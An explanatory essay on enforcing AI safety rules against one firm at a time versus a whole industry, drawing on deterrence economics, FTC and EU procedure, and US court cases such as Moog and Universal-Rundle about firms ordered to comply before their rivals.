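# Enforcing AI safety rules one firm at a time, and how firms evade them

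## What enforcement against one firm at a time means

Case-by-case enforcement means applying a rule through separate proceedings against individual firms, each with its own investigation, decision and appeal. Competition and consumer protection authorities do much of their work this way. As a result, regulators regularly pursue one firm for an unlawful practice while other firms continue the same practice during the case, which often lasts years.

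A firm under investigation tends to notice that it has been singled out. Tait (1960), a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, wrote in *Equitable Treatment of Competitors* that "Why pick on me?" was a common question at the agency. A company called Rabiner & Jontow raised much the same objection before a federal appeals court in 1967. It no longer denied breaking the law, but objected that the FTC had ordered it to stop while its competitors remained free to continue (*Rabiner Jontow Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, OpenJurist). The judges answered that no court had ever set aside an order on that ground alone, and that the most the company could hope for was a stay, or suspension, of the order.

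AI regulators face the same choice between dealing with one firm and dealing with all of them. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Shortly before the office gained its enforcement powers, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described two ways the office might begin. It could ask all developers that had signed the EU's code of practice to show how they were keeping their commitments, or it could wait for a specific failure.

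### The basic terms

Suppose a law requires developers to test every large AI model for dangerous capabilities before release, and five developers skip the tests. Under case-by-case enforcement, the regulator opens proceedings against one of them and leaves the other four for later. Under industry-wide enforcement, the regulator acts at about the same time against all or most firms that follow the practice. In this example, it demands test records from all five developers in the same month and orders them all to test.

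Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the firm that paid it, as when the fined developer tests its next model. General deterrence is the effect on other firms, as when the other four start testing because they have read about the fine. The European Commission's *General deterrence vs. specific deterrence* makes the same distinction for drivers, and attributes general deterrence to a public perception that lawbreakers risk being detected and punished. With one case and five offenders, specific deterrence can change the conduct of only one firm, and whether the other four change theirs depends on what they conclude from the news of the fine.

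Evasion is breaking a rule while hiding the breach or escaping its consequences, as when a developer files a report on tests that it never ran. Avoidance is rearranging a product, company or release so that the rule no longer applies, as when a developer trains a model just below the size at which the testing duty begins. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses an older word, "avoision", for conduct that follows the letter of a law but goes against its purpose and saves the firm money. Such conduct is lawful, so it counts as avoidance. A regulator can fine an evader once it finds proof, but more investigation will not help against a successful avoider, and somebody has to change the rule or its interpretation.

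### The stages of a case

The stages below are modeled on the procedure the Federal Trade Commission (2025) describes in an overview of its powers.

| Stage | What the regulator does | Must the firm stop the practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Learns of the practice from a complaint, an insider or its own monitoring | No |
| Information request | Demands documents and answers | No. The firm must answer, and may contest the demand |
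| Formal opening | Issues a complaint against a named firm | No, unless a court grants an early injunction |
| Decision | Finds a breach and issues a cease-and-desist order, which tells the firm to stop on pain of penalties | Yes, generally 60 days after the agency serves the order, unless there is a stay |
| Appeal | Defends the order in court | Yes, unless there is a stay |
| Compliance check | Watches the firm and sues if it disobeys | Yes, with a penalty for each violation |

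The practice may have been illegal from the start, but until the fourth row little except the firm's own caution compels it to stop. Getting from the third row to the fourth can take a long time. A judge inside the agency holds a hearing much like a trial and issues an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the full FTC before any outside court hears the case. An order to sell off assets becomes binding only after all judicial review has ended, and the FTC must also wait until then to seek redress for consumers after an administrative order. Settling shortens this process because the firm consents to an order and gives up its right to judicial review.

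Regulators can act early. The FTC can ask a court to halt conduct while its own case proceeds, though in competition matters it has used this power mainly against mergers. The European Commission can order interim measures, but the European Court of Auditors, in *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020), found that it ordered none between the start of the current procedural regulation, Regulation 1/2003, and October 2019. The Commission had to prove irreparable harm to competition, and it feared that trying would slow the main case. The AI Act also provides escalating steps, which Christoph describes as information requests, then evaluations, then required measures, backed by fines.

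Enforcement against one firm has almost no direct legal effect on its rivals. US consumer protection law has an exception. Once the FTC has won a litigated case, it can seek civil penalties from other firms that continue the same practice knowing it to be unlawful. It usually proves that knowledge by showing that it sent them the decision or a synopsis. Because this power requires a litigated decision, the FTC gives it up if it settles quickly with the first firm.

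### Four claims against pursuing one firm

The argument against single-firm enforcement contains four separate claims. Evidence can support one and sink another.

**Cases are slow.** The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission took about four years on average from registering an antitrust case to making a formal decision, and up to eight in several cases, before any appeal. The Commission caused some of the delay itself, and firms caused some by answering information requests four to eight months late, or a year and a half late in the worst instances. These figures describe cases from the 2010s, and since 2018 the Commission has offered lower fines to firms that cooperate in antitrust cases other than cartels. Still, when the European Parliament and Council set new rules for large online platforms in the *Digital Markets Act* (2022), one reason they gave was that antitrust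 enforcement comes after the event and requires "extensive investigation of often very complex facts on a case by case basis". A four-year delay matters more for AI models than for chemical plants, which stay in use much longer.

**Rivals not yet under order keep the gain.** In Tait's example, watchmakers competed for favoured retailers by paying them unlawful advertising allowances, and the first company made to stop would probably have lost business. Companies harmed by competitors' infringements lose too, and perhaps deserve more sympathy than the offender under order. The European Court of Auditors noted that some of them may have lost much of their turnover or left the market in the years before a decision. Offenders also cannot easily agree among themselves to stop. Another FTC commissioner, MacIntyre (1965), in *Some Criteria for Applying Industry-Wide Enforcement Measures Under the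 Robinson-Patman Act*, described citrus growers whose illegal brokerage payments were reducing their already shrinking profit margins. A pact to end the payments would itself have raised antitrust problems. When the FTC brought about 84 complaints against them, every grower consented to an order.

**The pursued firm therefore resists, and the others wait.** This is an inference from the first two claims. If obeying means losing customers to competitors, each month of delay has a value, and legal fees may be cheap by comparison. The watchmakers' case supports the inference that the pursued firm resists. The three companies had objected to going first. Counsel for one readily accepted an order on condition that the FTC issue the same order against the other two at the same time, and the other two made similar offers. By Tait's account, all three complied sooner as a result.

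The second half is much less secure, because ordinary deterrence theory predicts that rivals will hear of the penalty and start to comply. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, reviewed research on pollution control and found substantial general deterrence, with signs that it fades and that its reach is limited. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, add that news of a penalty also reassures firms that already comply that others do not gain by cheating. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War and estimated that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply if the 5 percent were caught and punished. If that is roughly right for firms, a single case may be plenty or far too little,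 depending on whether the 75 percent can see other offenders go unpunished.

**Firms change their structure and practices faster than enforcement cases proceed.** *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) says companies under risk-based AI rules are likely to shift functions across organisational or national boundaries, pass risk on to downstream users, and replace regulated practices with similar but less visible ones. The paper treats these moves as rational adaptations to competition, which makes them more likely to recur. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that observers have so far documented little such conduct under the AI Act, and they rely on earlier examples. In one, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

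That episode shows that firms do change form, but it is little evidence of how quickly they do so, which is what the claim is about. It also isn't specific to single-firm enforcement, since the crop rules applied to every producer, and producers still got around them. A single-firm order is easier to evade if the regulator writes it around one company's product or legal entity, because the company then has less to rearrange.

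### The case in its favour

Enforcement capacity, the number of cases a regulator can run at once with its staff, money and information, is always short. Tait said the FTC had neither the funds nor the people to investigate and try all competitors at once. Investigating a whole industry takes a lot of staff time even before anyone brings a case. The European Commission's 2015 inquiry into e-commerce took a team of about 15 full-time staff between 18 and 24 months, and the European Court of Auditors counted only four such inquiries since 2005. A regulator that had to wait until it could act against every firm might never act, and MacIntyre quoted an appeals court as saying that orders "would be forever pending". The AI Office may be especially short of capacity, as Christoph describes a small unit for the riskiest models and an even smaller supply of independent experts able to evaluate them.

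Facts also differ between firms that seem to be doing the same thing. Tait gave the example of sellers who advertise medicines for the same complaint but with different ingredients and claims, so that one order would not fit them all. Defences differ too, since one seller accused of price discrimination may be able to show that its costs justified the prices, and another may not. Of the five developers who skipped the safety test, one might have run an equivalent test under another name.

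A case against one firm can also set a precedent that clarifies the rule for others. Developers know little about what a duty to test "adequately" requires until somebody decides a case about it. The FTC had a similar problem with companies that sold reprocessed oil without disclosing its earlier use. It believed this was illegal but had no direct court precedent. It tried one company, Mohawk Refining, and five others agreed to accept orders that would take effect only if Mohawk lost. One trial thus settled the question for all six, with the same starting date for any orders. This hybrid of individual and industry-wide enforcement worked because the five were willing to let their own outcome depend on another company's defense.

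Enforcement against one firm at a time also gives each firm the right to defend itself. The FTC may issue a complaint only if it has reason to believe that the particular firm broke the law, and the firm can then contest the evidence, have a hearing and appeal. These steps make cases slow, so anyone who proposes faster enforcement has to say which of them to shorten. MacIntyre recorded complaints that action against all firms at once harassed business and pushed competitors towards uniform prices.

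One way around the choice is an ex ante rule, which binds all covered firms in advance, without the regulator first having to prove harm in each case. The FTC can write rules against common unfair or deceptive practices, and the *Digital Markets Act* does something similar for the largest platforms. But a regulator can still enforce an ex ante rule against one firm at a time. The duty to test a model before release is such a rule, and it binds all five developers on the same day. If the regulator pursues only one of them for ignoring it, the other four gain the advantage that the watchmakers feared giving one another.

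### Why safety rules raise the stakes

The harm in a price discrimination case is mostly financial, and a court can order some of the money repaid. A breach of a safety rule can injure people who had no dealings with the firm. One of the penalties that Thornton and colleagues studied was against a Kentucky chemical plant that had stored fuming sulphuric acid in a tank with cast iron pipes instead of steel ones. In 1995 the pipes corroded and about 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped into the air in four hours. A thousand residents had to leave their homes, and several needed treatment for burns to their eyes, nasal passages and lungs. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced a penalty of $850,000, plus $650,000 to be spent on an emergency notification system. The penalty may well have made other plants more careful, but it could not undo the injuries or require other plants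 to replace their pipes.

Private lawsuits might fill part of the gap if firms expect to pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers of advanced AI would be unable to pay. The paper sees a problem with proof, because when harm arises from interactions among many AI systems, a victim may be unable to show whose system caused it, and the developers would probably escape liability under present rules. It also describes fierce competition that creates short-term pressure at odds with long-term safety.

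That competition makes the second claim more serious. If the regulator compels one developer to test, the testing delays its model by some months, and its customers move to the four developers that still skip the tests, then more people will use untested models than before the case began. How often this would happen depends on how long the tests take and how easily customers can switch. In a market for watches, the equivalent shift would have done the public very little harm.

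## Economic models of punishing one firm at a time

Economic work on law enforcement mostly starts from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, Becker's model predicts that a firm will break a rule if the gain exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by the penalty. A developer that would save $5 million by skipping a safety test, and faces a one in ten chance of a $40 million fine, skips the test because the expected fine is only $4 million. The regulator can change this result by catching more offenders or raising the fine, and raising the fine usually costs it less than hiring more investigators. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the theory built on this comparison.

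### The effect of delay

Becker's comparison leaves out how long a case takes, and the firm usually keeps earning from the violation until the case ends. Suppose four developers each gain $20 million a month by breaking a rule, and the regulator will pursue one of them and fine it $1 billion. Each is equally likely to be pursued, so each faces an expected fine of $250 million. All four keep breaking the rule until the case ends. Each has gained $250 million after 12.5 months, so breaking the rule is profitable if the case lasts longer than that.

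The European Court of Auditors found that antitrust cases took four years on average. If cases against AI developers took as long, each developer would gain $960 million in that time. A regulator that pursued one in four developers would need a fine above $3,840 million to deter them.

The figure of 12.5 months depends on the assumptions that the pursued firm pays the fine but keeps its earlier gains, and that firms value a dollar next year as highly as a dollar today. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change, or when the regulator pursues more firms.

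| Version of the example | Breaking the rule pays if the case lasts longer than |
|---|---|
| As above | 12.5 months |
| Firms discount future money by 1 percent a month | 11.8 months |
| The regulator also takes back the pursued firm's gains | 16.7 months |
| The regulator pursues two of the four | 25 months |
| The regulator pursues all four | 50 months |
| The regulator pursues all four and takes back their gains | It never pays |

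Repayment has a much smaller effect than pursuing more firms, because three of the four developers still keep everything they gained. With all four under investigation, the original fine would deter them even if the cases took four years.

The example favors the regulator because it assumes that the other three developers stop when the first case ends, and they may well carry on. Suppose the regulator could stop its target on the first day but left the others alone. No developer knows in advance who the target will be, so each has a three in four chance of earning $20 million a month undisturbed, or $15 million a month on average. After 16.7 months, these expected earnings equal the expected fine. Speeding up the first case therefore has a limited effect, and the regulator also has to reach the other three soon.

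Once the regulator has chosen a developer to punish, a fixed fine can give that developer a reason to prolong the case. If it expects to lose, it will pay $1 billion whether it stops the breach now or when the case ends. Continuing the breach earns it $20 million a month, so it gains from every month of delay that costs less than that in legal fees. A fine that rose by more than $20 million for each further month of breach would remove this incentive.

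### Two competing firms

In Becker's model, a firm decides in isolation whether to break a rule, but in a competitive market the gain from breaking it also depends on whether rivals obey it. The next table gives invented profits for two firms, A and B.

| | B complies | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A breaks the rule** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

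Without enforcement, A and B each earn more by breaking the rule, whether the other complies (4 instead of 3) or breaks it too (2 instead of 1). Both therefore break the rule and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both complied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the citrus growers in MacIntyre's account seem to have been in one.

Now suppose the regulator penalizes only A, by 2, for breaking the rule. Breaking it would earn A 2 if B complies and 0 if B does not, while complying would earn A 3 or 1, so A complies in either case. B faces no penalty and keeps breaking the rule, so A earns 1 and B earns 4. If the regulator threatens both firms with the same penalty, both comply and each earns 3.

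Firm A therefore prefers industry-wide enforcement (3) to no enforcement (2), and no enforcement to a case against itself alone (1). A firm in this position should fight a case that singles it out and welcome one that also covers its competitors. The watchmakers in Tait's account behaved roughly this way.

General deterrence is possible in this game, but it depends on how likely B thinks it is to be punished next. B gains 1 by breaking the rule while A complies. With a penalty of 2, B will comply only if it thinks its chance of being punished next is above one in two. With a penalty of 10, a chance above one in ten is enough.

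Firms that compete for years may also escape the dilemma without a regulator, if each complies only as long as the other does. An order against A could upset this understanding, because A could no longer respond to a breach by B with one of its own.

How much A loses by complying alone depends on how easily customers can switch to B. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a standard model of competition in which several firms build products on one provider's language model. With two firms, A's profit before fixed costs is proportional to the square of

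2 − γ − 2a + γb

where a and b are the costs per unit of A and B, as a share of the highest price that any customer would pay, and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. A loses when its own costs rise and gains when B's costs rise. Suppose that both firms have costs of 0.20 and that complying with a safety rule raises them to 0.25. The formula then gives these changes in profit:

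| | Rule enforced against A only: A | Rule enforced against A only: B | Rule enforced against both: each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar products (γ = 0.9) | −21% | +10% | −12% |
| Very different products (γ = 0.1) | −13% | +1% | −12% |

If the products are very different, A loses about as much under single-firm enforcement as under industry-wide enforcement, so it has little reason to complain about going first. The argument about rivals is strong mainly when customers see the products as interchangeable.

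Tsoy's main results also cast some doubt on whether AI safety is a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-firm table, compliance brings a firm only costs, whereas in Tsoy's model a safer product is cheaper to operate, because accidents cost the downstream firms money through lost reputation or penalties. Competition then generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Minimum safety requirements raise the provider's safety investment, though strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

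But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a proper audit procedure and sufficiently large fines, so no firm waits its turn in a queue of cases. The model also excludes catastrophic risks. When a breach harms strangers and nobody can trace the harm to the firm, compliance is closer to a pure cost, and the two-firm table is probably a better guide than Tsoy's model.

### An announced order of priority

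A regulator that can handle only one case may still be able to make everyone comply. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) looks for ways to deter offenders with as little punishment as possible, because punishment is scarce and costly. Kleiman explained the idea with a two-person game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

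In one game, complying with a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, and the penalty for violating it is $15. Al moves first, and the enforcer can punish only one violation per round. If only one of them violates, he pays $15 for certain. If both violate, the enforcer picks one at random, so each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of complying. Each therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Al knows that Bob will violate if he does, so both violate every round and only one is punished.

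The enforcer then announces that if both men violate, Al will be the one to pay. Al complies, because the $15 penalty is more than the $10 cost of complying. That leaves the enforcer free to punish Bob, so Bob complies too, and the enforcer never has to punish anyone. The method makes a difference when the cost of complying is between half the penalty and the full penalty. Below half, choosing at random whom to punish would be enough, and above the full penalty, no order of priority would work.

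In theory, the enforcer can extend the list to any number of players, since nobody wants to be the first violator. For larger groups, Kleiman recommends "dynamic concentration", in which the enforcer focuses on some offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to take on more. A temporary effort can have a lasting effect if it moves the group from mostly violating to mostly complying. Kleiman and Kilmer find that concentrated sanctions achieve this with less punishment than "equal opportunity" ones, and that warnings help.

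This result is consistent with the two-firm table, where B was free to break the rule because the penalty applied only to A. Suppose instead that the regulator threatens to pursue A first, and to turn to B if A complies. Once A complies, B would earn 2 by breaking the rule (4 minus a penalty of 2) and 3 by complying, so it complies. One credible threat that moves from firm to firm can therefore be as effective as two simultaneous cases.

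This works only if the enforcer is still free when Bob decides, so the threat alone must make Al comply. Suppose that a case takes two rounds, that Al can keep violating in the meantime, and that the penalty is still $15. Al now saves $20 by violating, which is more than the penalty, so he violates. The case against him takes up all of the enforcer's capacity, and Bob can violate without risk until it ends. Similarly, if the first case occupies a regulator for four years, the second firm can violate without risk for those four years.

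In theory, a penalty of $15 for every round of violation would restore deterrence. Al would owe $30 for two rounds, so he would rather comply. Bob would owe the same if the enforcer reached him later and could punish past violations, so he would have a reason to comply even while the enforcer was busy. But he would have to believe that the enforcer would eventually reach him, and a firm that expects a change of government or a takeover may not.

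A single firm that can't be deterred can weaken the threat against the others. One of five developers may break the rule no matter what the regulator announces, because it expects to win in court or because complying would cost more than the penalty. In Kleiman's game, where every round starts afresh, the regulator could rank that developer last. The other four would then still face certain punishment, because the regulator would deal with any of them first. This fails when cases are long, because the regulator may already be busy with the stubborn developer when another one breaks the rule.

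As evidence that the method can work, Kleiman cites HOPE, a probation enforcement program, and a drug crackdown in High Point that involved few arrests. Both dealt with individual offenders, who generally have far less money than a large company to prolong a case. They provide some evidence that people respond to a concentrated threat, but little support for applying the method to AI developers.

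### When to concentrate and when to spread

In Kleiman's game, the enforcer knows about every violation and is limited only by its capacity to punish. Many regulators also have trouble finding violations. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, examines this problem using the example of speeding drivers, although his main interest is school tests.

If ten police cars can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine for speeding is $200, drivers who don't know where the police are face an expected fine of $20 a mile. Drivers who gain only $10 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, so the police should keep their positions secret. If drivers gain $50 a mile instead, they will speed everywhere unless the police announce their positions. Announcing is then better, because drivers will slow down on the ten miles where they know they would be fined $200.

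Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the desired action difficult or expensive. In schools, this means telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover. If a regulator has one inspection team for five developers and picks its target at random, each developer's expected fine for a breach is a fifth of the full fine. Random inspection will deter all five if the gain from a breach is smaller than that. If the gain is larger, but still less than the full fine, random inspection will deter none of them, and the regulator can secure one developer's compliance by announcing that it will inspect that developer.

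An order of priority cannot improve on this when detection is the bottleneck, because once the team is committed to the named developer, the regulator would not learn of a breach by any of the others. Which economic model fits an AI regulator therefore depends on the rule. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a required document, so the regulator could enforce that duty with Kleiman's method if cases were quick. Finding out whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities takes expert evaluators, who are scarce, so enforcing a rule about capabilities is closer to Lazear's road.

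The regulator can also concentrate its effort at certain times. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that intermittent periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best monitoring strategy under various assumptions about the police's goals. Traffic data from the Belgian police supported implications of the theory. A driver caught during a random crackdown may have done nothing worse than drivers who sped the week before. On this theory, a company may likewise be right that it was singled out arbitrarily, even if the regulator chose the best strategy.

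A regulator that can see differences between firms has a reason to choose its targets deliberately. Garvie and Keeler modeled a pollution regulator with limited powers and resources, and found that in most circumstances firms with higher costs of cutting pollution receive a larger share of the regulator's resources and face higher penalties. This agrees with Lazear, since firms that can comply cheaply need less pressure to do so. It also means the regulator will often pursue the firms with the most to gain from resisting. That is sensible as long as the penalty can change their behavior, but if a firm's compliance costs exceed any penalty the regulator can impose, pursuing it wastes the regulator's resources.

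### Stricter treatment of past offenders

Another way to concentrate enforcement is to watch firms with a bad record more closely. Winston Harrington modeled this in 1988 to explain a puzzle about American pollution control. As *Regulatory dealing* summarizes it, the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violators it observes, and when it does, the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. By Becker's comparison, almost every firm should violate the rules, yet firms comply a significant part of the time.

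*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes Harrington's scheme as two groups of firms with different inspection probabilities and fines. Firms move between the groups based on what inspectors have found.

Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period. In the lenient group, the regulator inspects a quarter of firms each period and fines violators 4, so the expected fine is 1. In the strict group, it inspects half of firms and fines violators 15, so the expected fine is 7.5. A violation moves a firm from the lenient group to the strict one, and the firm moves back when an inspection there finds it complying.

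Both expected fines are below the compliance cost of 10, so a firm that considered only the current period would never comply. A firm that looks ahead will comply while it is in the strict group. If it violated there, it would stay in that group and pay an average of 7.5 per period in fines. If it complies, it returns to the lenient group after two periods on average, and can then violate for about four periods before an inspector catches it again. Over those six periods it spends 20 on compliance and 4 on fines, an average of 4 per period. The prospect of returning to the lenient group therefore leads the firm to comply a third of the time.

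This scheme is useful to a regulator with little capacity, because the regulator can reserve most of its effort for recent offenders. But the firm in the example still breaks the rule two-thirds of the time. If each period were one model release, an AI developer would test only two models in every six. A regulator might tolerate that for minor pollution, but it would be hard to defend for tests of dangerous capabilities. The scheme also needs frequent inspections to move firms between the groups, but a developer that releases two models a year would take three years to complete one cycle.

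Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's result depends heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and may not hold otherwise. AI developers differ a great deal and know their own costs much better than any regulator does. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory, compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

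*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere. Suppose a company has two plants, complying costs 10 at each, and the expected penalty for a violation is 7 per plant. The company would rather pay 14 in penalties than 20 for compliance. If the agency offers to overlook one plant as long as the other complies, the company's cost falls to 10 and it accepts. To a competitor, the overlooked plant would look like weak or unfair enforcement, even though the agency got more compliance than its penalties alone could have produced.

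### A simulated regulator of AI companies

Harrington's firms have no competitors to watch and respond only to how the regulator treats them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in one version of a simulation with six competing AI providers and one regulator. The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds. The regulator responds to incidents with measures ranging from voluntary commitments to audits and sanctions against single providers. An audit makes the provider's research and development 15 percent less efficient for three months. A sanction also reduces research efficiency, and cuts the provider's outside funding by 10 percent. In the version where fixed rules determine everyone's decisions, the regulator has a cooldown of eight months after an audit and ten after a sanction.

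In that version, a provider moves up to 6 percentage points of its budget from research to safety if the regulator has recently acted against it, but does not react to action against a competitor. The simulation therefore assumes specific deterrence and omits general deterrence, so it cannot show whether one sanction would make the other five providers more careful. It also assumes that audited providers lose ground to their rivals. In another version, language models make the strategic decisions for the providers and the regulator, which gives providers more room to react to news about a competitor.

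Dave and colleagues' results concern the design of benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI models compete, and especially what happens when evaluators keep the test questions private. They did not set out to measure the effect of sanctions. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading provider's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and by the end of the run the provider had recovered to about 68 percent of the market. A rule that made providers respond to sanctions against competitors would be easy to add, but choosing its strength would require evidence about how real firms respond.

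## Court rulings on firms bound before their rivals

In the 1950s and 1960s, several American companies asked the courts to delay FTC orders against them until their competitors had to obey similar ones. Their arguments give some idea of how much firms expected to lose by having to comply first, a figure that economic models have to assume. The rulings also decided who would bear that loss.

Most of these cases concerned price discrimination. Section 2(a) of the Clayton Act, as the Robinson-Patman Act amended it in 1936, forbids sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for similar goods if the difference may substantially lessen competition. A seller has a defense if its costs justify the difference, or if it cut a price in good faith to match a competitor's.

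### Moog and Niehoff

C. E. Niehoff & Co., a Chicago manufacturer, sold about $2 million of car parts in 1949 to wholesalers known as jobbers. The more a jobber bought in a year, the less it paid, and the biggest buyers got discounts of 10 percent plus 7 percent. The hearing examiner in the FTC's *In the Matter of C. E. Niehoff & Co* (1955) found that jobbers had very thin margins. One large jobber received about $9,000 in discounts from all its suppliers in 1950, more than its net profit of about $6,400. The FTC ordered Niehoff to stop charging competing jobbers different prices.

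Moog Industries also sold car parts at volume discounts. Every customer who testified denied being harmed by Moog's pricing, according to *Regulation of Business*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. The FTC still inferred probable harm from the size of the price differences, the small profit margins and the strong competition in the trade. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this inference in 1956.

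Both companies then asked for a delay. Niehoff told the FTC that it would have to go out of business if it had to charge a uniform price while its competitors did not. Moog told the Eighth Circuit that it would suffer serious financial loss. In the question the U.S. Supreme Court (1957) later agreed to decide, Moog added that volume discounts were standard in the industry and that the FTC had proceeded against only two of its many competitors.

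The Eighth Circuit ruled against Moog. The Seventh Circuit, which heard Niehoff's appeal, agreed that the company had broken the law but suspended the order until the court chose to bring it into force. One judge dissented. Tait reported that the timing would depend on how the FTC proceeded against Niehoff's competitors.

The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the conflict in January 1958 in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), a short unsigned opinion that sided with the FTC in both cases. The justices reasoned that the agency was better placed than a court to judge which firms competed with one another and whether an apparently common practice really was common. The agency could also weigh the harm to competition from postponing an order, and only it could decide how to spend its money and staff time. A court should therefore overturn the FTC's decision on timing only for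 a "patent abuse of discretion", and should not consider the matter if the firm had never raised it with the FTC, as Moog had not.

The Court made no finding on whether Niehoff would have gone out of business. Under its reasoning it didn't need one, because the FTC had already considered and refused the request.

### Universal-Rundle

The exception for "patent abuse of discretion" was narrow, but two companies tried to use it in 1965. One was United Biscuit, which gave grocers discounts of up to 6 percent on cookies and crackers. Its two major competitors, National Biscuit and Sunshine, were already under FTC orders against similar discounts. United suspected that they were still giving them, so it asked to see the compliance reports they had filed. The FTC refused, partly because it had not yet acted on the reports. United then asked for a delay until the FTC had finished with its competitors.

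In August 1965 the Seventh Circuit rejected the request in *United Biscuit Company of America v. Federal Trade Commission* and treated the competitors' compliance as a separate question. United's complaint shows that even when all the main competitors are under orders, a firm may still fear that it will be the only one to obey.

About ten weeks later, three judges of the same court reached a very different result for Universal-Rundle, a manufacturer of plumbing fixtures. One of them, Schnackenberg, had written the court's opinion in Niehoff's case. The FTC had issued its complaint against Universal-Rundle in 1960 over a discount averaging 10 percent for customers who bought by the truckload. Some smaller customers could not afford a truckload. In June 1964 the FTC ordered the company to stop charging competing customers different prices.

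Universal-Rundle had said nothing about its competitors' prices during the four years of the case. A month after the order, it asked for a stay while the FTC investigated the whole industry, and supplied these figures:

| Manufacturer | Market share | Average truckload discount |
|---|---|---|
| American Standard | 32% | 18% |
| Kohler | 15% | 18% |
| Eljer | 10% | 18% |
| Crane | 9% | 18% |
| Briggs | 6% | 13% |
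| Universal-Rundle | 5.75% | 10% |
| Rheem | 5% | 17.5% |

The company had left its sales to Sears, Roebuck out of its market share figure, so the table makes it look somewhat smaller than it was. It also said it had lost money in each of the previous three years, while its five leading competitors had all reported profits within the previous two years.

The FTC refused the stay. The Seventh Circuit (1965) called the FTC's approach an "obvious injustice" because it had picked one of the smallest manufacturers, with the smallest discount, and left the larger ones alone. The judges thought "the giants in the field would be the real benefactors", and told the FTC to investigate the industry. They quoted FTC commissioner Jones, who had said in a speech that February that industry-wide enforcement was "almost a constitutional imperative".

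The FTC appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). It held, fairly narrowly, that Universal-Rundle's evidence was too weak to show that the refusal of a stay was a patent abuse of discretion.

Universal-Rundle's evidence was weak on two points. First, it showed that competitors gave bigger discounts, but not that those discounts put any customers at a disadvantage to others. Truckload discounts are not illegal in themselves, and the FTC had acted because some Universal-Rundle customers who could not use them were competing with customers who could. In Philadelphia, for example, only one dealer bought by the truckload, and it paid $23,251 for four orders that would have cost $25,796 at the ordinary wholesale price. Second, the company's evidence of injury was a statement by its marketing vice president that he expected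 it to lose sales, which the Court dismissed as "unsupported speculation".

The justices added a remark that they did not need to decide the case. Even if a firm proved that all its competitors were breaking the law in the same way, and that an order might cause it substantial financial injury, the FTC "would not necessarily be obliged" to wait. Under the holding alone, a firm with better evidence could have hoped for a stay, but the remark meant that such evidence might not be enough.

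The Court did set a limit, saying that the FTC has no "unbridled power" to bring proceedings that would arbitrarily destroy one of many lawbreakers in an industry. A firm invoking this limit would probably have to show both that the order threatened its survival and that the FTC had no sensible reason for acting against it first. Neither Niehoff nor Universal-Rundle showed both.

Universal-Rundle lost its argument about unequal treatment, but making it gained the company time. By May 1967, seven years after the complaint, no court had ruled on the company's challenge to the order itself, because the Seventh Circuit had put that question aside to deal with the stay. The smaller dealers in Philadelphia were still waiting too, which shows that a firm's claim of unequal treatment can prolong the unequal treatment of other firms.

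### Rabiner & Jontow

The coat maker Rabiner & Jontow made its plea later in 1967, from an even weaker position. The FTC had invited 310 garment manufacturers to accept orders against unequal advertising allowances, and 298 had signed, but Rabiner & Jontow refused. It had paid allowances to six large stores in three cities and nothing to competing stores that bought the same goods.

The company argued that most of those 298 firms were not its competitors. By its count, about 500 firms made women's coats and suits, and the FTC's complaint had involved only seven or eight of them. The appeals court answered that even if coats and suits were the right market, the company had not shown that violations were common there and had never given the FTC any names. In the opinion published by OpenJurist, the judges added that every order of this kind includes the defense of meeting competition in good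 faith, so Rabiner & Jontow could match an allowance that a competitor offered a particular store.

### What the cases say about harm

These rulings leave the disadvantage of going first with the firm under order, unless it can show that the FTC behaved arbitrarily. They provide very little information about how large that disadvantage was or how often firms faced it.

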